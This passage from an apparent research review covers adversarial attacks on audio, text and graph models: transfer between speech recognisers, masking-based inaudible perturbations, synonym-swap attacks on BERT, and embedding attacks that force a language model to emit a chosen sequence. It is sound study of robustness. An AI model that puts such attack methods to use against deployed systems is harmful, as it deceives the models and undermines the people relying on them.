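For images, the attack had to control the k most probable classes, in order. With k = 3, it might make a network given a picture of an aeroplane rank car first, bird second and frog third. The score was the share of the k positions that matched the target ranking, and guessing would give 10%. Perturbations made on one CIFAR-10 network scored over 30% on another when k was 1, but the score approached 10% as k grew. The score stayed above 95% on the source network.

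The score gives credit for each matching position, so multiplying the chances for four digits doesn't explain this effect. Each position became harder to control on the second network as the attack targeted more positions. A demanding target can therefore weaken transfer even when partial success counts, and it does so for pictures as well as sound.

For speech, Olivier and colleagues trained five small recognisers from different random starting weights, without self-supervised pretraining. The attack only had to add the word "But" to the start of the transcript and leave the rest unchanged. It succeeded on at least 96% of recordings on the source model and transferred to the other models 18% of the time on average, with rates from 11% to 28% for individual pairs. They compare this with the 0% transfer rate for whole-sentence targets in earlier work. The two experiments differ in model as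 well as target, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the target.

The main experiment provides a closer comparison, because the same perturbations can be scored as either targeted or untargeted attacks. On the four models without self-supervised pretraining, they rarely produced the attacker's sentence, scoring under 8% as targeted attacks, but they raised the word error rate against the correct transcript to between 63% and 91%. When Olivier and Raj applied other perturbations made on a pretrained model, also at 30 decibels, to four recognisers without pretraining, the word error rate rose by less than two percentage points, so noise at that volume doesn't alone explain the errors.

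Olivier and Raj also ran separate untargeted and targeted attacks on the same pairs of models. The last column of the table measures errors against the attacker's target sentence, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Source model and receiving model | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, untargeted attack | Word error rate against the target, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
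| Recurrent model to one with the same encoder | 5% | 121% | 86% |
| Transformer to recurrent model | 5% | 14% | 96% |
| Recurrent model to transformer | 4% | 34% | 108% |
| Wav2Vec2 to another from the same pretrained weights | 6% | 80% | 48% |
| Large Wav2Vec2 to smaller Wav2Vec2 | 4% | 37% | 63% |

In the first pair, the two recognisers shared an encoder, the part that turns sound into internal features. The untargeted attack ruined the second recogniser's transcripts, but the targeted attack barely moved them towards the target. The last pair had different architectures and separate pretraining. The untargeted attack did much less damage than in the first pair, but the targeted attack worked better. So the precision of the target matters, but pretraining still has an effect.

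The two columns of attacks are not fully comparable because the untargeted attack used a fixed SNR of 25 decibels, while the targeted attack kept shrinking its perturbation as long as it still worked on the source model. This left the targeted perturbations barely strong enough for the source model, with little margin to work on other models.

### The feature-overlap hypothesis

Olivier and colleagues explain both findings by the features that two models share. An attack with a precise target must change many features at once, so it transfers only if the second model uses nearly all of them. The researchers suggest that self-supervised pretraining makes this overlap more likely.

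Suppose an attack relies on 20 features and transfers only if the second model has all of them. If each feature is present with an independent probability of 50%, the attack transfers about once in a million attempts. If the probability is 95%, it transfers 36% of the time. An attack that relies on one feature would transfer 50% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. A moderate increase in overlap can therefore raise the transfer rate by a much larger factor for an attack that relies on many features than for one that relies on few.

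They base their argument about pretraining on the redundancy of speech. People can still understand a recording with most of its frequencies removed, so a recogniser needs only some of the available features to transcribe it. Two recognisers trained from scratch may use different ones. A model pretrained to predict hidden parts of the speech must learn many more features, so two such models should have more of them in common.

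The experiments support the claim that precise targets transfer worse, and the ablation links pretraining to transfer. But Olivier and colleagues didn't identify the features in any recogniser or measure how many of them two models share. They acknowledge that checking whether pretraining increases this overlap would be difficult, and offer only the argument from redundancy.

Their measurements also suggest that the amount of overlap between two models' features isn't enough to explain transfer. Attacks from a large HuBERT model scored 69% in characters on a large Data2Vec model, another pretrained recogniser, but attacks in the opposite direction scored only 30%. The number of shared features is the same in both directions, so transfer must also depend on which features an attack uses or how closely it fits the peculiarities of its source model.

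### Denoisers and fine-tuned copies

Untargeted attacks on audio models can also transfer poorly, which suggests that a demanding target is not the only obstacle. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, which studies models that take a noisy speech recording and output a cleaner one. The researchers made perturbations quiet enough for the speech to mask them, and aimed to make the denoiser's output as unintelligible as possible.

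Without an attack, the four denoisers the researchers tested raised a standard intelligibility score by about 0.04 on average. Under direct attack, the denoisers lowered it by between 0.49 and 1.25. When the researchers applied each perturbation to the other three denoisers, those denoisers still raised the score by 0.03 to 0.08, about as much as usual. The perturbations also failed to transfer between three versions of Demucs, one of the four denoisers.

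Schwarzer and colleagues then made transfer easier by allowing louder perturbations and computing each one on two versions of Demucs before testing it on the third. This slightly reduced speech quality, more so in noisy or echoing recordings, but the speech remained intelligible.

These attacks did not aim for a chosen output, but their criterion for success was still demanding. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes one label, whereas an attack on a denoiser succeeded in this test only if it made the output unintelligible over several seconds. The strict limit on loudness may also have reduced transfer. Schwarzer and colleagues cite earlier work in which audible perturbations transferred between denoisers, and in Crawford and colleagues' image experiments, larger perturbations affected other networks more often.

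Untargeted attacks transfer very well from a public recogniser to a copy that someone has fine-tuned (trained further) on their own recordings. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TransferBreaker* with four public recognisers in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Perturbations made on the public model, at an SNR of at least 27 decibels, raised the average word error rate of the fine-tuned copies from 16.4% to 92.6%. Two of the four recognisers were versions of Whisper, which learns from transcribed speech, so this kind of transfer doesn't require self-supervised pretraining.

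Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on up to 1,000 hours of speech from the Polish parliament, but the extra data gave little protection against the attack. Increasing the amount from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the word error rate under attack by four or five percentage points, to about 82%.

A copy starts with all the public model's weights, so nearly every explanation predicts that it will inherit weaknesses. It could keep the same brittle features, the same arrangement of features, or the same random weights in directions that neither set of recordings uses. The result shows how long an inherited weakness can last, but not which of these causes it. Nafez and colleagues didn't test targeted attacks.

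As a defence, they fine-tuned a Polish copy of Whisper on perturbations made using the public model, which reduced its word error rate under such attacks from 87% to 22%. The rate was still 58% when the attacker made the perturbations using another copy, fine-tuned on different recordings with the same defence. The first copy had lost much of the weakness it shared with the public model, but it still shared other weaknesses with the second copy. A model evidently has many adversarial directions, and training can remove some of them while leaving others.

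### Shared features, shared geometry and quirks of one model

If non-robust features explain adversarial examples, these results mean that the training data don't determine which brittle patterns a model learns. Targeted attacks from pretrained models had little effect on recognisers trained from scratch on LibriSpeech, even though both had learned from the same transcripts. The attacks had more effect on the recogniser trained on Common Voice. The explanation can still hold if different training tasks favour different patterns, as Li and colleagues' results on images also suggest. But then it can't predict transfer from the data alone, so transfer is a weaker test of it.

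The speech experiments also did not test whether the patterns in the perturbations help a recogniser to transcribe ordinary speech. The equivalent test made the image evidence convincing. Without it, the transfer that sometimes occurs could be due to a flaw that pretrained models share and that is useless for recognition.

Superposition could also explain these results. In experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, attacks transferred when networks arranged their features in similar ways. Self-supervised pretraining could produce similar arrangements, even if it didn't increase the number of shared features. None of the speech studies measured the arrangement, so the higher transfer rates between pretrained models support both accounts equally. Both accounts have difficulty explaining the 0% transfer between DeepSpeech models with the same data and starting weights, unless having to match a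 whole sentence magnifies small differences between the models.

There is also direct evidence that attacks fit the quirks of their source model. Olivier and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off some of the source model's units, while computing each perturbation. In the example they plotted, the attack without dropout succeeded faster on the source model but worked much worse on the others. In the small digit recogniser without an MFCC front end, the transfer rate fell from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500. A perturbation can therefore contain a part that works on other models and a part that works only on its source, and a longer search can add more of the second.

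Most of the apparent difference in transfer between speech and images seems to come from what the attacker demands, since single labels transferred about equally well for both and precise targets transferred badly for both. Sound itself may still matter, because speech is redundant, which could let recognisers rely on different features. The denoising attacks also failed to transfer, even though they did not aim for a chosen output. But no experiment has yet compared an image model and an audio model using equally demanding targets and perturbations of comparable strength.

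## Linearity, geometry and human hearing in audio models

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the one-step attack FGSM from the claim that networks respond almost linearly to small changes, and their main evidence for the claim was that the attack works on images. On speech recognisers, FGSM fails when the attacker wants a particular sentence. This failure may have more to do with requiring a particular sentence than with a lack of linearity, though some researchers have concluded from it that the linear explanation doesn't hold for sound.

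### One-step attacks and chosen sentences

Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that an attacker can make the speech recogniser DeepSpeech output almost any phrase. They computed gradients through the network and its MFCC front end, back to every sample of the waveform. For each of 100 recordings, they picked ten wrong phrases at random as targets and counted a success only if the transcript matched the target exactly. The attack ran for up to 5,000 steps and kept lowering the limit on the perturbation's size until it no longer found a solution.

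The attack succeeded for every recording and target, with a mean perturbation of −31 decibels, which means the perturbation's largest sample was about 2.8% of the recording's largest sample. For comparison, the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is 3.1% of the brightness range.

Carlini and Wagner found that a single FGSM step was not enough to produce a chosen phrase, which they attributed to the non-linearity of the MFCC computation and the recurrent layers. They plotted the loss along the FGSM direction and along the direction of a perturbation known to work. The loss fell faster at first along the FGSM direction but soon levelled off, while the other direction eventually produced the target phrase. They call their results preliminary evidence that "linearity does not hold on the audio domain".

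The plot does show that the loss curves, but Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements show the same for image networks, which FGSM still fools.

Carlini and Wagner also report that FGSM did cause untargeted errors in DeepSpeech, so the front end and recurrent layers don't stop a one-step attack by themselves. An untargeted attack succeeds if a single letter is wrong, but a targeted attack has to control the character scores in nearly all of DeepSpeech's 50 frames a second. As with transfer between recognisers, even a small chance of failure at each frame makes success over a whole sentence unlikely.

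The size of the perturbation also depended heavily on the target. Making DeepSpeech output nothing took less than −45 decibels, while making it output the maximum of 50 characters a second took −18 decibels. The perturbation's peak was therefore at least 22 times higher for the densest text than for no output.

Classifiers that give a whole recording one label avoid this difficulty, and FGSM is a common baseline attack on them. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019) uses FGSM and white noise as baselines for stronger attacks. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) applies FGSM to waveforms and notes that accuracy falls further as the allowed perturbation grows, although an attack with many steps is stronger, as with images.

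In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019), Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues attacked networks that classify environmental sounds or speech directly from the waveform. A single fixed perturbation, added to every recording, succeeded more than 83% of the time in untargeted attacks and more than 85% in targeted ones. In a perfectly linear classifier, a fixed perturbation shifts the score of every input by the same amount, so the linear account roughly predicts this result. But the same thing would happen if the perturbation contained a faint pattern that the network associates with a class. Abdoli and colleagues also cite a similar perturbation that caused errors in DeepSpeech on up to 88% of new recordings, so even that network responds consistently to some fixed directions.

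Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) repeat the non-linearity explanation in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*. They add that an earlier attempt with FGSM produced only an altered spectrogram (a grid of time against frequency), not a sound. This obstacle is separate from non-linearity, because the frames of a spectrogram overlap and an arbitrary change to the grid may not match any waveform. Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by changing the waveform itself.

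The difficulty of the target therefore explains FGSM's failure at least as well as anything peculiar to sound. The results are still consistent with the narrower linear account, in which a steep slope spread over many inputs makes a network vulnerable. In Carlini and Wagner's plot, the slope was a good guide near the original recording and became a poor one only further away.

### How attacks change a network's internal responses

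In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) compared how attacks affect the internal responses of image and audio networks. They gave a network many related inputs and recorded the outputs of one layer, which form a cloud of points. They call each cloud a manifold, but it consists of internal responses, while the data manifold and the perceptual manifold consist of inputs. A class cloud contains the responses to many examples of one class, such as one word spoken by 50 people. An exemplar cloud contains the responses to many slightly perturbed versions of one picture or recording.

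Two measures describe how easily a later layer could tell such clouds apart. Manifold capacity is

α = P / N

where N is the number of dimensions and P is the largest number of clouds that a flat boundary can typically separate into two groups. If each cloud is a single point, the capacity is 2. It falls as the clouds get larger or their centres become more alike. Manifold width is

R · √D

where R is the cloud's radius and D its effective dimension. A cloud with a radius of 0.5 has a width of 2 if it spreads over 16 dimensions and 4 if it spreads over 64. Wider clouds are harder to separate.

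For images, Dapello and colleagues used an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and one whose first stage imitates monkey visual cortex, including the random noise in its responses. For sound, they trained networks to identify which of 793 words was in the middle of a two-second clip. The first stage of these networks is a cochleagram, a time-frequency grid modelled on the ear. One network was ordinary, one was adversarially trained, and several added random noise to the cochleagram. The attacks changed the waveform.

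Noise made the audio networks more robust, up to a point. The best noisy network was almost as robust as the adversarially trained one. It kept much of its robustness when the noise was switched off after training, so the noise did more than disrupt the attacker's gradients.

Two geometric patterns appeared in both images and sound. First, stronger attacks widened the class clouds and made their centres more correlated, though less so in the more robust networks. Second, in the noisy networks, the responses to weakly attacked inputs overlapped with the range of responses that noise alone produced, and a linear classifier struggled to tell the two apart. This overlap shrank as the attack grew. More noise hides larger attacks, but in the image networks where the researchers measured this, it also made the class clouds overlap and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures.

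Adversarial training produced a less consistent pattern. In the image network, exemplar clouds stayed about equally wide from layer to layer, so small changes in the input remained small inside the network. In the audio network, the capacity for attacked sounds matched that for clean sounds only at the final averaging layer. The two results use different measures, so comparing them may exaggerate the difference between the networks.

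The measurements do not fully support Dapello and colleagues' conclusion that the same mechanism degrades classification in vision and hearing. An attack that causes errors has to move responses towards those of other classes, so we would expect wider and more similar clouds of responses whether the cause was a steep slope, non-robust features or superposition. The audio and image networks also shared most of their architecture, and a cochleagram is rather like a picture. The noise results are more informative, because the researchers changed the noise deliberately and robustness changed with it. However, they cite earlier work on images in which noise protected less when it followed ordinary learned filters, so the fixed first stage may also matter.

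### Perturbations that people cannot hear

A loud sound can make a quieter one at a nearby frequency impossible to hear, an effect called auditory masking. A loud tone at 1,000 hertz can hide a faint one at 1,100 hertz but not an equally faint one at 4,000 hertz. A perturbation may therefore be inaudible during a vowel and obvious in the pause after it, even though its size is the same in both places under every norm.

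Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, built an attack around this effect. They divided each recording into short overlapping windows and found the loud peaks in each window's spectrum. From these peaks and the quietest sounds people can hear, they calculated a masking threshold θ(k) for every frequency k. With p(k) for the perturbation's level in decibels at that frequency, the attack minimises

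loss for the target sentence + α · average over k of max(0, p(k) − θ(k))

The second term is zero if the perturbation stays below the threshold everywhere. The attack first finds a small perturbation that works, then removes the L∞ limit and reduces the audible part. It raises α while the recogniser still outputs the target sentence and lowers α when the attack keeps failing.

All 1,000 attacks on the Lingvo speech recogniser succeeded. Qin and colleagues then recruited 80 people online to compare 100 of the altered recordings with the originals and with recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

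| Listeners' judgment | Unaltered recording | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Attack with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Picked the unaltered recording as more natural than the attacked one | – | 82% | 66% |
| Judged a recording identical to the unaltered one | 85% | 24% | 76% |

When people judged one recording at a time, they did not report noise significantly more often in the masked examples than in clean speech. When they compared the two directly, they picked the original 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the masked perturbations were hard to notice but not inaudible. Carlini and Wagner's attack limits the perturbation's largest sample, which spreads a faint sound evenly over the recording, including the parts with nothing to mask it.

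Standard loudness measures are also poor predictors of how similar two music clips sound to people. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, asked 200 volunteers to compare ten-second clips with altered versions. The rank correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and the listeners' judgments was 0.18 when they rated similarity and 0.26 when they chose the more similar of two versions. The best existing measure, which compares the internal features of a pretrained music model, had a correlation of 0.44 on the second task.

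These correlations probably understate how well the signal-to-noise ratio works for gradient attacks. Liu and colleagues used simulated changes, including shifts in pitch and speed. A small change of speed shifts every sample, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls sharply even if the music sounds almost the same. Random noise and noise in a single frequency band were closer to real attacks, but the reported correlations cover all the changes together.

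A defence can also succeed by making attacks audible. *Dompteur* (2021) used listening tests to compare successful attacks on the recogniser Kaldi and on a hardened version. Attackers could still cause the errors they wanted in the hardened version, but their perturbations had to fall within the range that people can hear. Robust accuracy based only on a norm could fail to reflect that improvement.

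### Why "invisible to humans" needs a model of hearing

Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature by how a perturbation within the budget can affect it, not by whether people notice it. For sound, a norm is a poor measure of what people notice. The weakest English consonants are nearly 30 decibels quieter than the loudest vowels, so a perturbation of −31 decibels could be almost as strong as a faint "th". It might weaken or imitate a sound that listeners use to tell two words apart. That consonant would be a non-robust feature by the definition, even though people hear it. Conversely, a strong pattern masked by a vowel could be robust under the norm but inaudible.

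Whether people seem to hear a feature depends on the task they are given. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) studied synthetic commands that a recogniser transcribed correctly, but that nobody in an earlier study could write down. When people heard such a clip played forwards and backwards, they picked the version with speech in it 70.6% of the time. They also chose the missing last word of a familiar phrase 67.6% of the time and solved spoken sums 64.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50% in all three tasks. The clips were heavily distorted speech rather than recordings with a small perturbation, and the recogniser was not a neural network. But the results show that people can take in content that they can't transcribe, so a failed transcription doesn't prove that a feature is imperceptible.

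A model misled by an adversarial example reacts to a difference that people ignore. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) examined the opposite mismatch, in which models of vision and hearing ignore differences that are obvious to people. A model metamer is a synthetic input that a model treats as equivalent to a natural one because both produce nearly the same internal responses. Some audio metamers are unrecognisable to people. Training a model to disregard inaudible changes addresses adversarial examples but not metamers. A model of masking also covers only part of hearing, because it predicts whether people can detect a sound but not whether they would recognise it as a word.

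### Adversarial training on bird sounds

If networks gain accuracy from non-robust features, adversarial training should lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, as it does on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) found that it improved performance on unaltered recordings. They trained two kinds of network to identify bird species, using FGSM to perturb the spectrograms, and tested them on seven collections of recordings. They measured performance by average precision, averaged over species, which has a maximum of 1.

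Adversarial training raised the mean score on unattacked recordings from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for the other. The largest gain was from 0.25 to 0.32, on a collection with a lot of background noise and overlapping calls. Scores stayed almost the same on the collection where they were highest.

This is consistent with the account of non-robust features, because the networks learned mostly from clear recordings of single birds and were tested on very different recordings, from microphones left running outdoors. A brittle pattern that predicts the species in the first kind of recording may be useless in the second, so a network could do better without it. Mouton and colleagues found something similar on tissue images, where adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images but raised it on corrupted ones. The expected drop in accuracy applies to test data that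 resemble the training data, so the seven collections can't show whether it occurs. The gains also tended to be larger where the training and test recordings differed more, although seven collections are too few to establish a trend.

It is less clear that the networks improved because they dropped non-robust features, since they remained easy to attack. Training used a budget of 0.1, but PGD with half that budget destroyed nearly all the performance of every network. At a budget of 0.01, the more robust network's score for retained performance rose only from 0.03 to 0.15, where 1 means no loss. The training method also perturbed the network's weights, which is meant to flatten the loss and improve generalisation. The ordinary networks were trained without this step, so it could account for some or all of the gain.

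### Guarantees that depend on the representation

Heinrich and colleagues limited the size of changes to the spectrogram, while Dapello and colleagues limited the size of changes to the waveform, so their limits are not comparable. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same problem affects mathematical guarantees of robustness.

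Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an input, each with different Gaussian noise, and returns the most common answer. If the true share of noisy copies that get this answer is at least p, and p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The guarantee holds for any attack, but only in the space where the noise was added.

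Park and colleagues tested spoken keywords and environmental sounds. With σ = 0.0025 on the waveform, the median radius was 0.008 for both, which corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 84 decibels for the keywords and 91 for the environmental sounds. The ratios differ because the environmental clips are longer. A five-second clip has five times as many samples as a one-second clip of the same average loudness, so its L2 norm is √5 times as large, a difference of 7 decibels, and the same radius is a smaller fraction of it.

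The median radii are identical because at least half the clips in each dataset reached the largest radius the test can report. With 10,000 noisy copies per clip and the chosen confidence level, that maximum is about 3.2σ, or 0.008 here. The medians therefore don't show which classifier is more robust.

With the strongest noise tested, σ = 0.02, the guarantee for keywords covered perturbations at least 66 decibels quieter than the recording. In the attacks on speech recognisers by Olivier and colleagues, the perturbations averaged 30 decibels quieter, making them about 60 times larger relative to the recording. Although the tasks differ, the guarantee covers little of what attackers do.

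Adding the noise to the spectrogram instead seemed to help on environmental sounds, where the share of clips with a correct answer and a nonzero radius rose from 65.5% to 68.4%. For keywords, the share fell slightly, from 92.1% to 91.6%. These figures don't show which method protects better against altered sound, because a limit on changes to the spectrogram doesn't translate into a limit on changes to the waveform.

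Routine processing after the noise step also affects the results. When Park and colleagues clipped all sample values to the range from −1 to 1, the share for keywords fell from 92.3% to 80.1% at the weakest noise level. They had scaled the recordings to an average power of 1, so clipping removed the peaks of the speech itself and changed the waveform over 200 times as much as the noise did. The guarantee remained valid, but it applied to a classifier that includes the clipping step. Park and colleagues recommend first deciding which changes a model should withstand, then adding noise to the representation in which those changes occur.

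## Text, graphs and games

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can't make a word slightly different. Text, graphs and board games have discrete inputs, which change only in whole steps: someone swaps a word, adds a link or places a stone. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, therefore replace the norm with a distance d suited to each kind of data. An altered input x′ is adversarial if

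f(x′) = y′ and d(x, x′) < γ

where y′ is the attacker's chosen wrong class and γ is the budget. For text, d can measure how far the meaning has moved.

Some explanations carry over to discrete inputs better than others. Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity argument relies on thousands of tiny simultaneous changes, but a 20-word sentence allows at most 20 word swaps, none of them tiny. Arguments about small steps off a smooth data manifold also fail, because nothing lies between two neighbouring sentences. Both arguments still apply inside a language model, which turns words into continuous numbers. The non-robust features explanation carries over once a set of allowed swaps replaces the norm, since a pattern can predict the label and still reverse when someone picks a different synonym. Superposition concerns directions inside the network, so it doesn't require a continuous input either.

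### Swapping words for synonyms

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts text attacks by what they change. Character-level attacks add typing errors, which a spell-checker can often catch. Word-level attacks swap, insert or delete words, and sentence-level attacks paraphrase a passage or add a distracting sentence. Synonym swaps come closest to the usual definition of an adversarial example, because the text should keep its meaning.

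Kuleshov and colleagues' attack tries every allowed replacement for every word, keeps the most damaging versions and repeats. The altered text must stay close to the original in meaning, and a language model must assign the two similar probabilities. The attack replaced about 10% of the words on average. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk classified the altered texts about as well as the originals and gave the writing similar ratings. The table shows the models' accuracy at labeling Yelp reviews positive or negative.

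| Model | Unaltered reviews | Random changes | Chosen swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (linear) | 88.0% | 86.8% | 44.5% |
| Recurrent network | 94.7% | 94.5% | 33.2% |
| Convolutional network, words | 94.2% | 94.7% | 34.5% |
| Convolutional network, characters | 94.9% | 93.1% | 49.8% |

As with images, random changes did little harm. But readers can see the swaps, and some are poor synonyms. In one spam message, "application" became "petition" and "accepted" became "recognized". The filter's output changed from 100% spam to 89% not spam. A person would still call the message spam, but the wording is odd.

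DNA provides a stricter test because several three-letter groups encode the same building block of a protein, so an attacker can change letters without changing the protein. Kuleshov and colleagues trained models to distinguish real mouse gene sequences from copies with half the letters randomly changed. Swapping 9–10% of the letters lowered a recurrent network's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9%.

Larger pretrained models are vulnerable too. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) attacked the language model BERT with four methods that could change at most 15% of the words in a text. One of them, TextFooler, replaces the most influential words with near-synonyms. When BERT classified texts as positive or negative, TextFooler lowered its accuracy from 93.2% to 25.3% on the single sentences of SST-2, and from 91.5% to 0.8%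 on the much longer film reviews of IMDB. The 15% limit allows many more swaps in a long review, so the larger drop on IMDB fits the idea that the effects of several swaps add up, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in models that search for documents, score answers or generate text. Word swaps chosen by following gradients tend to produce nonsense. Swaps suggested by a model trained to fill in missing words leave the text much more readable and still succeed.

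### Chance correlations between words and labels

Naive Bayes learns each word's weight from how often the word occurs in each class. It has no hidden layer where features could overlap and no random starting weights. Its failure shows that word statistics alone can make a classifier vulnerable.

Kuleshov and colleagues blame chance correlations. Suppose "definitely" happens to occur more often in the positive training reviews, while "certainly" does not. An attacker can then make a negative review look more positive by replacing "certainly" with "definitely". Take a word that has no real connection with either class and should occur c times in the training texts of each. The logarithm of the ratio between its two actual counts varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(2/c). Among V such words, the expected number whose log ratio exceeds t is about

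V · [1 − Φ(t / √(2/c))]

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. With 50,000 words and c = 50, more than 1,000 words will be at least 1.5 times as common in the positive reviews by chance. With four times as much text, only about one will. Real vocabularies always contain rare words, so the problem shrinks more slowly in practice, but it should matter less for models trained on huge collections of text.

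Every model trained on the same texts can learn a chance correlation in them, so attacks that exploit it can transfer between models. This means the correlation is not a quirk of one network, but it is not a useful non-robust feature either, because it predicts nothing about new texts. Flaws of this kind may also explain some of the shared weaknesses that Crawford and colleagues found in image networks.

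The transfer results are consistent with a mixture of causes. On Yelp, the swaps lowered the attacked model's accuracy by 44 to 62 percentage points and that of the other models by 4 to 14. The largest drops in other models, 14 points each for the recurrent network and the word-level convolutional network, came from swaps made to fool Naive Bayes. Those swaps could exploit only word statistics, so the networks must have learned some of the same statistics. Most of the accuracy loss didn't transfer, perhaps because each model also has its own weaknesses, or because the search stops once it fools the attacked model.

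The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues could show whether word swaps exploit chance correlations or useful features, but nobody appears to have run it on text. If the swaps exploited only chance correlations, a new model trained on the relabelled texts should do no better than guessing on fresh, unaltered ones. Useful features would raise its accuracy. Kuleshov and colleagues expect some of both, since a word such as "awfully" may really be more common in one class and still appear in "awfully great deal".

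Zhang and colleagues assume that non-robust features cause the vulnerability and try to filter them out. They add a layer after BERT and train it to predict the label, with a penalty on how much information about the text it passes on. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 0.8% to 52.2% on IMDB and from 9.1% to 68.6% on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. However, the penalty applies to all information, so the gain doesn't show that the discarded patterns were non-robust features. Accuracy on unaltered text barely changed, so those patterns can't have improved predictions much. Chance correlations would fit this result at least as well as non-robust features.

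### Small changes to embeddings

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. An attacker who can change these numbers can use FGSM or PGD as on an image, and the linear account applies here too. But an altered embedding usually matches no token, so people have no text to read and can't give an answer to compare with the model's. They can still hear a perturbed recording.

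Vulnerability to small embedding changes seems related to vulnerability to word swaps, because adversarial training on embedding changes also makes models less vulnerable to word swaps. It raised the accuracy of Kuleshov and colleagues' recurrent gene classifier under attack from 8.9% to 33.9%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, PGD training raised BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 9.1% to 59.0% on AG News, but only from 25.3% to 27.9% on SST-2.

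Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, changed the embeddings of a text's first few tokens to force a model to continue with a chosen sequence. The longest sequence the attack could force grew in proportion to the number of embeddings changed, in models with 33 million to 2.8 billion weights. Write d for the number of entries in an embedding, p for the bits per entry and V for the number of possible tokens. If fixing one bit of output takes χ bits of input, a single altered embedding can fix

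κ = d·p / (χ · log₂V)

tokens. Fort measured a χ of about 16 to 25 across the models. In one with 70 million weights, a single embedding could fix about 24 tokens, whereas fixing just one token by swapping input tokens took about eight swaps. Token swaps are much weaker because each gives the attacker only about 16 bits, compared with about 8,000 for an embedding. Per bit of input, Fort finds the two attacks equally strong to within a factor of two.

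Fort takes this as evidence that models are vulnerable because their inputs have many more dimensions than their outputs. But the formula includes only how many numbers an attacker controls, not how far each one moves. It is therefore better at explaining how much output an attacker can dictate than why a small perturbation is enough. Some proportionality is also unavoidable, because specifying a longer sequence takes more information in any system.

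*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) studies an attack that changes how text is split into tokens without changing the text itself. A model can split "robustness" into "robust" and "ness" or into "rob", "ust" and "ness", and an attacker can choose the split that does the most harm. The paper derives an upper limit on the harm that depends on the embedding weights, the steepness of the attention layers and the number of token changes. Training on randomly chosen splits made the model's response less steep. This fits the narrower linear account, which attributes vulnerability to steepness, though the limit doesn't show what causes the harm.

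### Overlapping features in language models

Stevinson and colleagues point out that the language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 dimensions, so the directions for its possible outputs can't all be at right angles. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested whether overlap between features' directions lets one feature influence another. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in two small language models, then picked pairs with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions.

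Pushing a model's activity along one feature's direction made words associated with a second feature more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap between the two directions. Part of this effect follows mathematically, because a push along one direction also moves the activity along any direction that overlaps with it. A stronger intervention, which followed gradients for particular tokens, worked about ten times as well but depended much less on the overlap.

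Gong and colleagues also placed text that activated one feature in front of a prompt and checked whether words linked to the other feature entered the model's 30 most likely predictions. For place names in Llama 3.1 70B, this happened 28.2% of the time with high-overlap text, 23.1% with low-overlap text and 24.5% with random text. For numbers in the 8B version, low-overlap text worked slightly better than high-overlap text. They had measured the overlaps in the small models, so the pattern carries over to larger ones weakly at best. The added text can also change which words should come next, so these prompts aren't adversarial examples. The study is evidence that features interfere in language models, but not that interference causes the errors they make when words are swapped.

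### Graph networks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and each node's features record which words the paper contains. A graph neural network repeatedly combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. An attacker can change the features or add and remove edges.

Kuleshov and colleagues tried to attack graph classifiers by changing only the order in which the nodes are listed. Accuracy on one set of molecules fell from 68.9% to 21.2%. But a standard graph network gives the same answer for any node order, so either their network depended on the order or the attack also changed the connections. They describe the attack as permuting the rows of the connection table, whereas reordering the nodes requires permuting the rows and columns together. The result is therefore weak evidence about graph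 networks in general.

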